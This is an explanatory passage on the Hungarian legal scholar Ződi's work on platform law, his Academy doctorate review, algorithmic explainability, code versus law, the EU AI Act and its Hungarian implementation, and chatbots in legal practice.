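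Ződi's claim that all platform law is ultimately about protecting users is harder to accept. He admits that the Copyright Directive mainly protects authors and publishers, and he counts competition and a healthy public sphere as equally important, though "perhaps subordinate", aims. His definition of a user is also very wide, since it includes any person or company that uses a platform, as Kinga Kálmán (2023) notes in a review of the book. Both a shopper and a business that advertises to the shopper are therefore users, and the aim of protecting users cannot by itself settle a conflict between them. For the used cars, Ződi had to settle it by asking which features of the old market were worth keeping.

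Kálmán considers the approach the book's main strength, because Ződi starts from the nature of platforms, while other lawyers stretch old concepts to fit them. Kálmán predicts that nobody in Hungary will be able to write on the subject without responding to Ződi, but also has two complaints. Ződi does not explain his method, for example why he compares the EU with the United States and leaves out China and South America. He also seldom criticises the rules he describes, even though he has a theory by which to judge them. There was hardly any case law on the new rules yet, which partly excuses this.

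### The reviewers and the defence

Ződi submitted the book itself for the title of Doctor of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. The entry in the Academy's repository, *Platformjog. Elméletek és hatályos szabályok* (2024), lists the 2023 edition as the work under review. He had finished the manuscript in 2022 but wrote the accompanying summary in May 2024, so the summary covers later events such as the closing arguments in the Google case. The Academy opened the procedure in November 2024. The reviewers were Csongor Herke, head of the department of criminal and civil procedure at the University of Pécs; the legal historian Barna Mezey; and the copyright scholar Péter Mezei. Their reviews were mostly favourable. In August 2025 Ződi answered the criticisms in *Válasz a bírálatokra* ("Reply to the reviews").

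All three reviewers asked in some form whether platform law exists as a field. Barna Mezey referred to Frank Easterbrook, an American judge who told a conference on internet law in 1996 that there was no more a law of cyberspace than a "law of the horse". Easterbrook argued that you could collect thousands of cases about people kicked by horses, but would have to study the general law of damages to understand them. Ződi admits he had not read the talk before. His simpler answer is that rules aimed specifically at platforms now fill thousands of pages, often have the word "platform" in the title, and use similar methods.

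He also repeats the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's reply, which is central to an article Ződi wrote with Mátyás Bódig for the *Cambridge Law Journal*. For the law, a horse is no different from a cucumber or a cat, but in cyberspace code controls behaviour directly. A person without the password cannot get in, whereas someone who breaks a law meets physical force only after many intermediate steps, if at all.

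Ződi agrees with Easterbrook that a field of law needs a body of doctrine. He argues that platform law has acquired one, because lawmakers respond to problems from media, competition and labour law with the same few devices, such as transparency duties and complaint procedures. His argument depends on whether a set of recurring devices amounts to doctrine, and he concedes that court decisions, from which doctrine usually grows, are still scattered. A sceptic could also argue that the devices borrowed from consumer law are an extension of that law rather than evidence of a new field.

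He then plays the question down. He chose the title "Platform Law" partly to provoke, and the reviews and a critical article by Tamás Klein in the journal *Jogtudományi Közlöny* convinced him that he had succeeded, perhaps too well. He says that if he had called the book "The Regulation of Platforms", the controversy would probably have disappeared and the text would have stayed almost the same. He also suspects that some specialists in the older fields are protecting their own subjects. But later in the reply he is glad that he avoided the other title, because it would have required him to cover taxation and environmental rules as well, so the name evidently mattered more than he first suggests.

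Barna Mezey's most emphatic criticism concerned the state. In the book Ződi denies that platforms threaten states, because a platform cannot send a policeman to anyone's house. He accepts that this argument was too thin and adds the example of the pandemic, when governments closed borders and organised vaccination while platforms provided the means for teaching and meetings. He argues that platforms have no currency, army, schools or hospitals of their own, and that as businesses they do not want a state's duties. They take over only fragments, such as settling disputes between buyers and sellers. This is a good argument that platforms will not replace states, but it does not answer the fear that they may weaken them. Control over public debate might be enough to do that, and Ződi himself says that platforms have transformed public debate.

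He separates this from his proposal that states should adopt the methods of platforms. He has in mind an administration that keeps a profile of each citizen, warns people when their car's registration is about to expire, and automatically issues all the necessary documents after an event such as a birth or a move. He does not mean a state-run social network or the nationalisation of Facebook, an idea he calls absurd. Ződi concedes that he had not discussed the dangers, and that governments could use such a system for manipulation and tyranny. He believes that publicity and safeguards in both the law and the algorithms can prevent this, and that governments will have little choice but to adopt such a system because citizens are used to doing everything by phone. The proposal still includes behavioural profiling, one of the practices that led him to call for user protection.

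Péter Mezei objected that a theory of platforms as instruments of control leaves out the fact that they are ordinary companies making a profit. Ződi largely concedes the point and does not think that platforms pursue a consistent political programme. They watch and influence people because their business depends on it, and he grants that billions of Google searches and most of the time people spend on Facebook involve no manipulation. This is a considerable retreat from his description of a market in which the operator manipulates demand, but he still maintains that the companies earn their money from surveillance and control, even if most individual uses are innocent.

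The reviewers disagreed about how Ződi had handled fundamental rights. In the review *Vélemény* ("Opinion", 2025), Herke found too little on these rights, especially free speech, although many legal disputes about platforms depend on them. Péter Mezei, the copyright scholar, thought that Ződi had given fundamental rights more room than he claimed. Ződi explains that he played the subject down so that readers would not expect a full treatment of free speech on platforms, which he thought too vast to begin. Herke also wanted more on how courts enforce the rules after a violation. Ződi does not address this point in his reply, but in the English article he explains that rules meant to prevent trouble attract little notice while they work, which makes them harder to analyse.

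Herke found China, India and Brazil missing from the book, and Péter Mezei found TikTok missing. Ződi agreed that the absence of Chinese platforms and regulation was a painful gap and promised to fill it in any new edition. He defended the work at the Academy's headquarters in Budapest on 27 October 2025, and the Academy awarded him the doctorate on 12 December.

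## Explainability, code and the AI Act, 2021–2026

In his 2018 book, Ződi placed most questions about AI among those for which lawyers had neither a rule nor a metaphor. *A mesterséges intelligencia szabályozási kihívásai* ("The regulatory challenges of artificial intelligence"; Török and Ződi, 2021) collects studies of these questions by Hungarian scholars, on subjects including ethics, data protection, public communication, the work of the courts and economic regulation. Pál Vadász wrote a chapter on discrimination by robots, and Török wrote one on how far constitutional law reaches beyond the state (Ludovika University of Public Service, *Regulatory challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Tamás Klein, who later criticised Ződi's idea of platform law, wrote the chapter "Robot law or human rights?".

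The university announced the book in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Ződi's next article on AI dealt with the narrower problem of what people can expect to be told after a machine decides against them.

### Reasons for a refused loan

Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a decision made by software. By 2022, hundreds of ethical codes, policy papers and scholarly works had called for it. In *Algorithmic explainability and legal reasoning*, Ződi (2022) objected that the term had become "semantically overloaded". It had come to overlap with transparency, fairness and other values that already have their own names. A bank could be transparent by publishing a full description of its scoring software, yet give a rejected applicant no reason for the decision. It could also give an accurate reason that is unfair.

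Ződi proposes reserving the term "explainability" for individual automated decisions, especially those based on machine learning. Such software finds its own patterns in data, and even its developers may not be able to tell how it reached a result. Used this way, explainability becomes a problem lawyers know well, because judges also have to give reasons for their decisions. In almost every legal system, a judgment contains the facts, the law and the application of the law to the facts. Ződi also argues that algorithmic decisions with legal effects should follow the same pattern.

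He describes the task as translation, an idea he had used in his doctoral thesis to explain how a client's story becomes a database search. People first translate the norms and the facts into data the software can process. Someone must then translate the output back into a proper legal justification.

One of his examples is software that automatically refuses an online credit application. Suppose the applicant's score is just below the bank's limit. Neither the score nor a list of the hundred variables behind it is a reason for the refusal. A translation into legal form would state the bank's rule (no loan if repayments would exceed a certain share of income), the facts (the applicant's income and existing debts) and how the rule applies to those facts. The applicant could then dispute any of the three, for instance by showing that they paid off one of the debts last year.

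But the software may have lowered the score because the applicant filled in the form at three in the morning. No norm makes the hour relevant, so the bank has nothing to translate it into, even if it predicts default well. In 2017 Ződi asked how the police could justify watching a man because of his shoe size. By the standard of the 2022 article, they could not. The problem is harder when the bank gives a convincing but false translation, citing income although the score depended on the hour. The parallel with courts does not remove this danger, because judges' written reasons may also differ from what moved them. With software, at least, someone can change one piece of data and run the program again to see whether the score changes.

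### The golf cart that cannot leave its path

Ződi had already found behavioural control by code in the DSA. This kind of control makes the forbidden act impossible, so it works without any decision about an individual. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (2025), Ződi and Mátyás Bódig, a professor of law at the University of Aberdeen, examine whether it will replace law and discuss three legal scholars who think that it changes law fundamentally.

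Roger Brownsword gives the example of a golf club that used to penalise players for driving their carts off the path, then acquired carts with satellite positioning that cannot leave it. He concludes that the players no longer face a norm, only a fact about what is possible. Mireille Hildebrandt prefers the term "technological normativity". This differs from legal normativity because a device can force or block behaviour without anyone deliberately issuing a rule. Code also takes effect without interpretation, unlike law, which works through written texts that people interpret and argue about.

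William Lucy goes furthest and writes of the "death of law". In his account, modern law treats people as identical abstract persons, judges them by the same general standards and accepts only a few excuses. Control by technology has none of these features, and Lucy expects law built on them to become obsolete.

Ződi and Bódig start by agreeing with Brownsword that a norm expresses what others expect of people and puts pressure on them to comply, but guides them as a norm only while they can still disobey. The player in the new cart is therefore not following a rule. But somebody has to set the cart's limits, and can do it well, badly or not at all. The rule that used to guide the players now guides the people responsible for the settings. Ződi and Bódig write that regulation is "always normative for some stakeholders and non-normative for others".

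Lucy had anticipated this reply, suggesting that even designers may have less control as systems come to act on data. Ződi and Bódig answer that this is a hypothesis, not the present reality. They accept that their account would fail if nobody bore responsibility for what the technology does to people. Their account therefore depends on responsibility, which is easier to preserve than control because legislators can hold a company liable for a system whose behaviour it did not foresee. The argument is of little help to the golfer, who has lost a choice no matter who is responsible for the settings. Ződi and Bódig deliberately leave the risks to freedom and autonomy for later work.

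The article's second argument is historical. Lucy and Brownsword base their picture of law mainly on what Ződi elsewhere calls lawyers' law, but state law has long also contained something close to what he calls technical law, which the article calls compliance regulation. Such regulation may require a building to have a fire alarm of a certain specification, whereas a duty not to injure others through carelessness leaves people to decide how to be careful.

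Compliance rules are easy to turn into checklists and then into software. Companies first use the software to help them comply, and regulators may later make it compulsory. Once the software can prevent every deviation, nobody needs to state the obligation any more. Traffic law could go this way if self-driving cars make road signs and traffic lights unnecessary. Governments have their own reasons to go along with this, since voters demand more regulation than governments can staff, officials lack technical expertise, and it is hard to refuse a device that saves lives.

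The article describes two other changes, both most visible on platforms:

- **Bespoke law.** Legislators increasingly write rules for a handful of known companies. When the authors wrote, the Digital Markets Act covered 22 services belonging to six companies, and the strictest chapter of the DSA covered 19 services. Regulators monitor these firms and negotiate with them, which gives the firms influence over the rules.
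- **Outsourced law.** The state leaves to private companies what it could regulate itself, as the DSA does with the limits of free expression. The result is a private legal system enforced mainly by code, in which users hardly ever meet the state.

Ződi and Bódig therefore expect the balance between several kinds of rules to keep shifting and call the death of law "premature at best". They expect courts to lose some of their influence over the law as disputes become rarer, and they see no guarantee that public authorities will keep control. Their forecast depends both on the forces that spread control by code and on those that hold it back, such as human rights, but they say much less about the second group, a weakness they partly admit.

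### Human rights as a product standard

The AI Act is a large new compliance regulation. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, hiring, policing and access to essential services. For these systems it relies on product conformity, the EU's method of checking goods against technical requirements before they are sold.

Ződi criticised this choice in a chapter for the Hungarian volume *Responsible AI*. According to Hungarian Conservative's *Hungarian Researchers Critique EU's AI Legislation and Warn About Societal Impacts*, he argues that the method was designed for physical goods with measurable properties and cannot prevent violations of human rights. An engineer can measure whether a kettle's handle gets too hot, but there is no comparable test for discrimination, freedom of expression, the rule of law or democracy.

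The example of the refused loan suggests that this objection is slightly too strong. A tester can calculate how often the bank's software rejects women and men with similar finances, and how often it is wrong about each group. But the figures do not show whether a difference is unlawful, because that depends on a legal judgement about whether the bank can justify it. The objection is more convincing for free expression and democracy, where it is unclear what a tester should count.

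Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit see a similar difficulty in *The EU AI Act* (2025). They describe the law as a hybrid of two EU traditions, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. They are more hopeful than Ződi, since they present the problems as ones to address as the Act is implemented and in later laws.

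The Act also has defenders. In *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, Pavlidis (2026) argues that fundamental rights serve in it as legal thresholds and trigger procedures. The police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. Developers of high-risk systems must look for risks to rights throughout a system's life and examine their data for bias. A breach of duties that protect fundamental rights counts as a "serious incident", as does physical harm. The Act therefore does not depend on product testing alone, and its bans do not require it. Ződi doubts whether anybody can reliably check the remaining duties, and Pavlidis also expects difficulties in implementation.

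Ződi returned to the point on 18 September 2025, at a discussion with Szabolcs Szolnoki, Hungary's deputy state secretary for technology. According to the Institute for Legal Studies' conference report, *The evolving role of legal scholarship*, he predicted that assessing a high-risk system's impact on human rights would become a "ticking exercise" for auditors. He also doubted that one law could suit very different sectors. He said that EU legislators do not think through how their digital laws relate to one another, and that modern governments over-regulate because they have made an "unfulfillable promise" to protect citizens from all harm.

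He was also cautious about transparency. Developers of the large models on which other AI products are built must publish information about those models, but he warned that this can produce a "sea of data" that the public cannot analyse. Experts, researchers and civil society would have to interpret it. This fits his 2022 article, which distinguished explanations of single decisions from information about whole systems.

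Ződi had become more relaxed about the Act's definition of AI. In an article earlier that year, which Herman (2026) summarises in *Az EU AI Act hazai implementációja* ("The implementation of the EU AI Act in Hungary"), he criticised the definition as too general to separate AI from ordinary algorithms and too static for systems that keep learning. He proposed identifying AI by its role in decisions, its ability to learn and its effect on society. The last criterion is awkward because the Act already sorts systems by the harm they may do, so their social effect would count twice. At the September event he recalled finding the Commission's "soft, philosophical" definitions impractical for IT professionals, but he thought most organisations would manage to work out which of their systems the Act covers. He expected nearly all of those in the public sector to be high-risk.

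### What Hungary enacted

Szolnoki said in September 2025 that the government would legislate only where the Act required it and use soft law (non-binding guidance) for most other matters. Ződi went further, saying that compliance would inevitably centre on soft law because relying only on binding rules was unworkable.

Parliament passed the implementing law, Act LXXV of 2025, and a government decree of 31 October added the details. The government had first planned to give the main tasks to a single body (Library of the Hungarian Parliament, 2025), but the final rules divide them. The National Accreditation Authority appoints and supervises the organisations that assess high-risk systems. The minister responsible for business development monitors the market, imposes fines and runs a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems. A Hungarian AI Council,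 whose members include the data protection and competition authorities and the central bank, coordinates policy and issues guidance.

Herman finds that the Hungarian system relies more on official control and formal audits than on soft law, contrary to what Szolnoki had announced. She adds that audits mostly check formalities and that human oversight of AI often exists only on paper. Her findings agree with Ződi's prediction but are weak evidence for it, because she worked from legal texts and earlier literature and observed no audits.

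*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

### Chatbots in legal work

Ződi's study of what chatbots can do for lawyers opened a 2025 issue of Fontes Iuris, the Hungarian Ministry of Justice's professional journal. He begins by distinguishing chatbots from older legal software. Since Leibniz in the seventeenth century, some thinkers have hoped to turn the law into a system of "if this, then that" rules from which a machine could derive decisions. Programs built this way for whole areas of law never became widespread, but the method is still used in payroll software, tax returns and automatic traffic fines. Chatbots generate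 text from statistical patterns in language, so nobody has to convert the law into rules first.

He sees two main uses for chatbots. They speed up work with texts, such as drafting documents, summarising long ones and sorting large numbers of them. They also supply ideas, such as a first overview of an unfamiliar field or a possible strategy for a case. Chatbots can also explain a problem in simple words to people without legal training, which may help those who have never had access to a lawyer.

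The obvious failing of chatbots is that they invent things. A New York court fined lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. One remedy is to search a reliable legal database first and have the chatbot write its answer from the passages found. Ződi accepts that this helps considerably but does not think it can remove every error. If the search finds a hundred passages and the user wants one paragraph, the chatbot must choose among them and distinguish the rule from the exception. Its training on other texts also influences the wording.

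The study mentions ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Ződi last consulted his sources in early March 2025. Since then, developers have released much stronger models that work through a problem in many steps, look up sources and revise their own drafts. These models weaken his argument that a chatbot goes straight from question to answer, while a judge moves back and forth between the facts and the rules. He also thought it completely unlikely that such systems would ever decide confidently between opposing arguments, which is now a risky prediction.

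Ződi's main argument is that some decisions should stay with people even if the software makes no mistakes. He draws the line much as he had in his introduction to the volume on legal technologies. In his view, machines can apply rules meant to prevent trouble, such as a speed limit or a product standard, because these concern things that can be measured. A criminal court has to weigh opposing arguments and moral blame, so he would never let a chatbot decide a case there, and he considers it dangerous even to rely on one when preparing the decision.

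He gives two basic reasons. A judge has free will and uses the written judgment to explain a choice made within the discretion the law allows. A judge also uses language as a member of a community, whereas a chatbot has only texts and, like the machines in his thesis, no world. Ződi borrows the linguist Emily Bender's phrase "stochastic parrot" for a machine that strings words together by probability.

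Ződi considers the objection that the route to a decision does not matter if the decision is good. He answers that people accept an unfavourable ruling only from someone whose authority they recognise, and nobody asks a small child or a stranger to settle a dispute. A judgment also sets a standard for later cases, and he asks what kind of democracy would let a machine do that. He concedes that attitudes to machines may slowly change, so the argument from authority could weaken. The democratic argument does not depend on how well the machine performs. But a parliament could vote to give a machine this power, as some legislatures have done for traffic fines, and Ződi would then have to rely on his claim that only a person can answer for a moral judgment.

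Credit decisions fall between these cases. They rest largely on measurable facts, but a refusal can change someone's life. Ződi also wonders whether a strong recommendation to a loan officer carries as much weight as a decision. He finds part of the answer in the data protection rules he had discussed in 2017, which cover automated decisions with legal or other serious effects and let the person concerned turn to a human being. But these rules are procedural and do not settle which decisions machines should never make.

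For the near future, Ződi worries less about robot judges than about the use of chatbots in the work that comes before a judgment. He suggests a code of ethics setting out the purposes, types of case and stages of work for which lawyers may use chatbots, and the checks lawyers must make.
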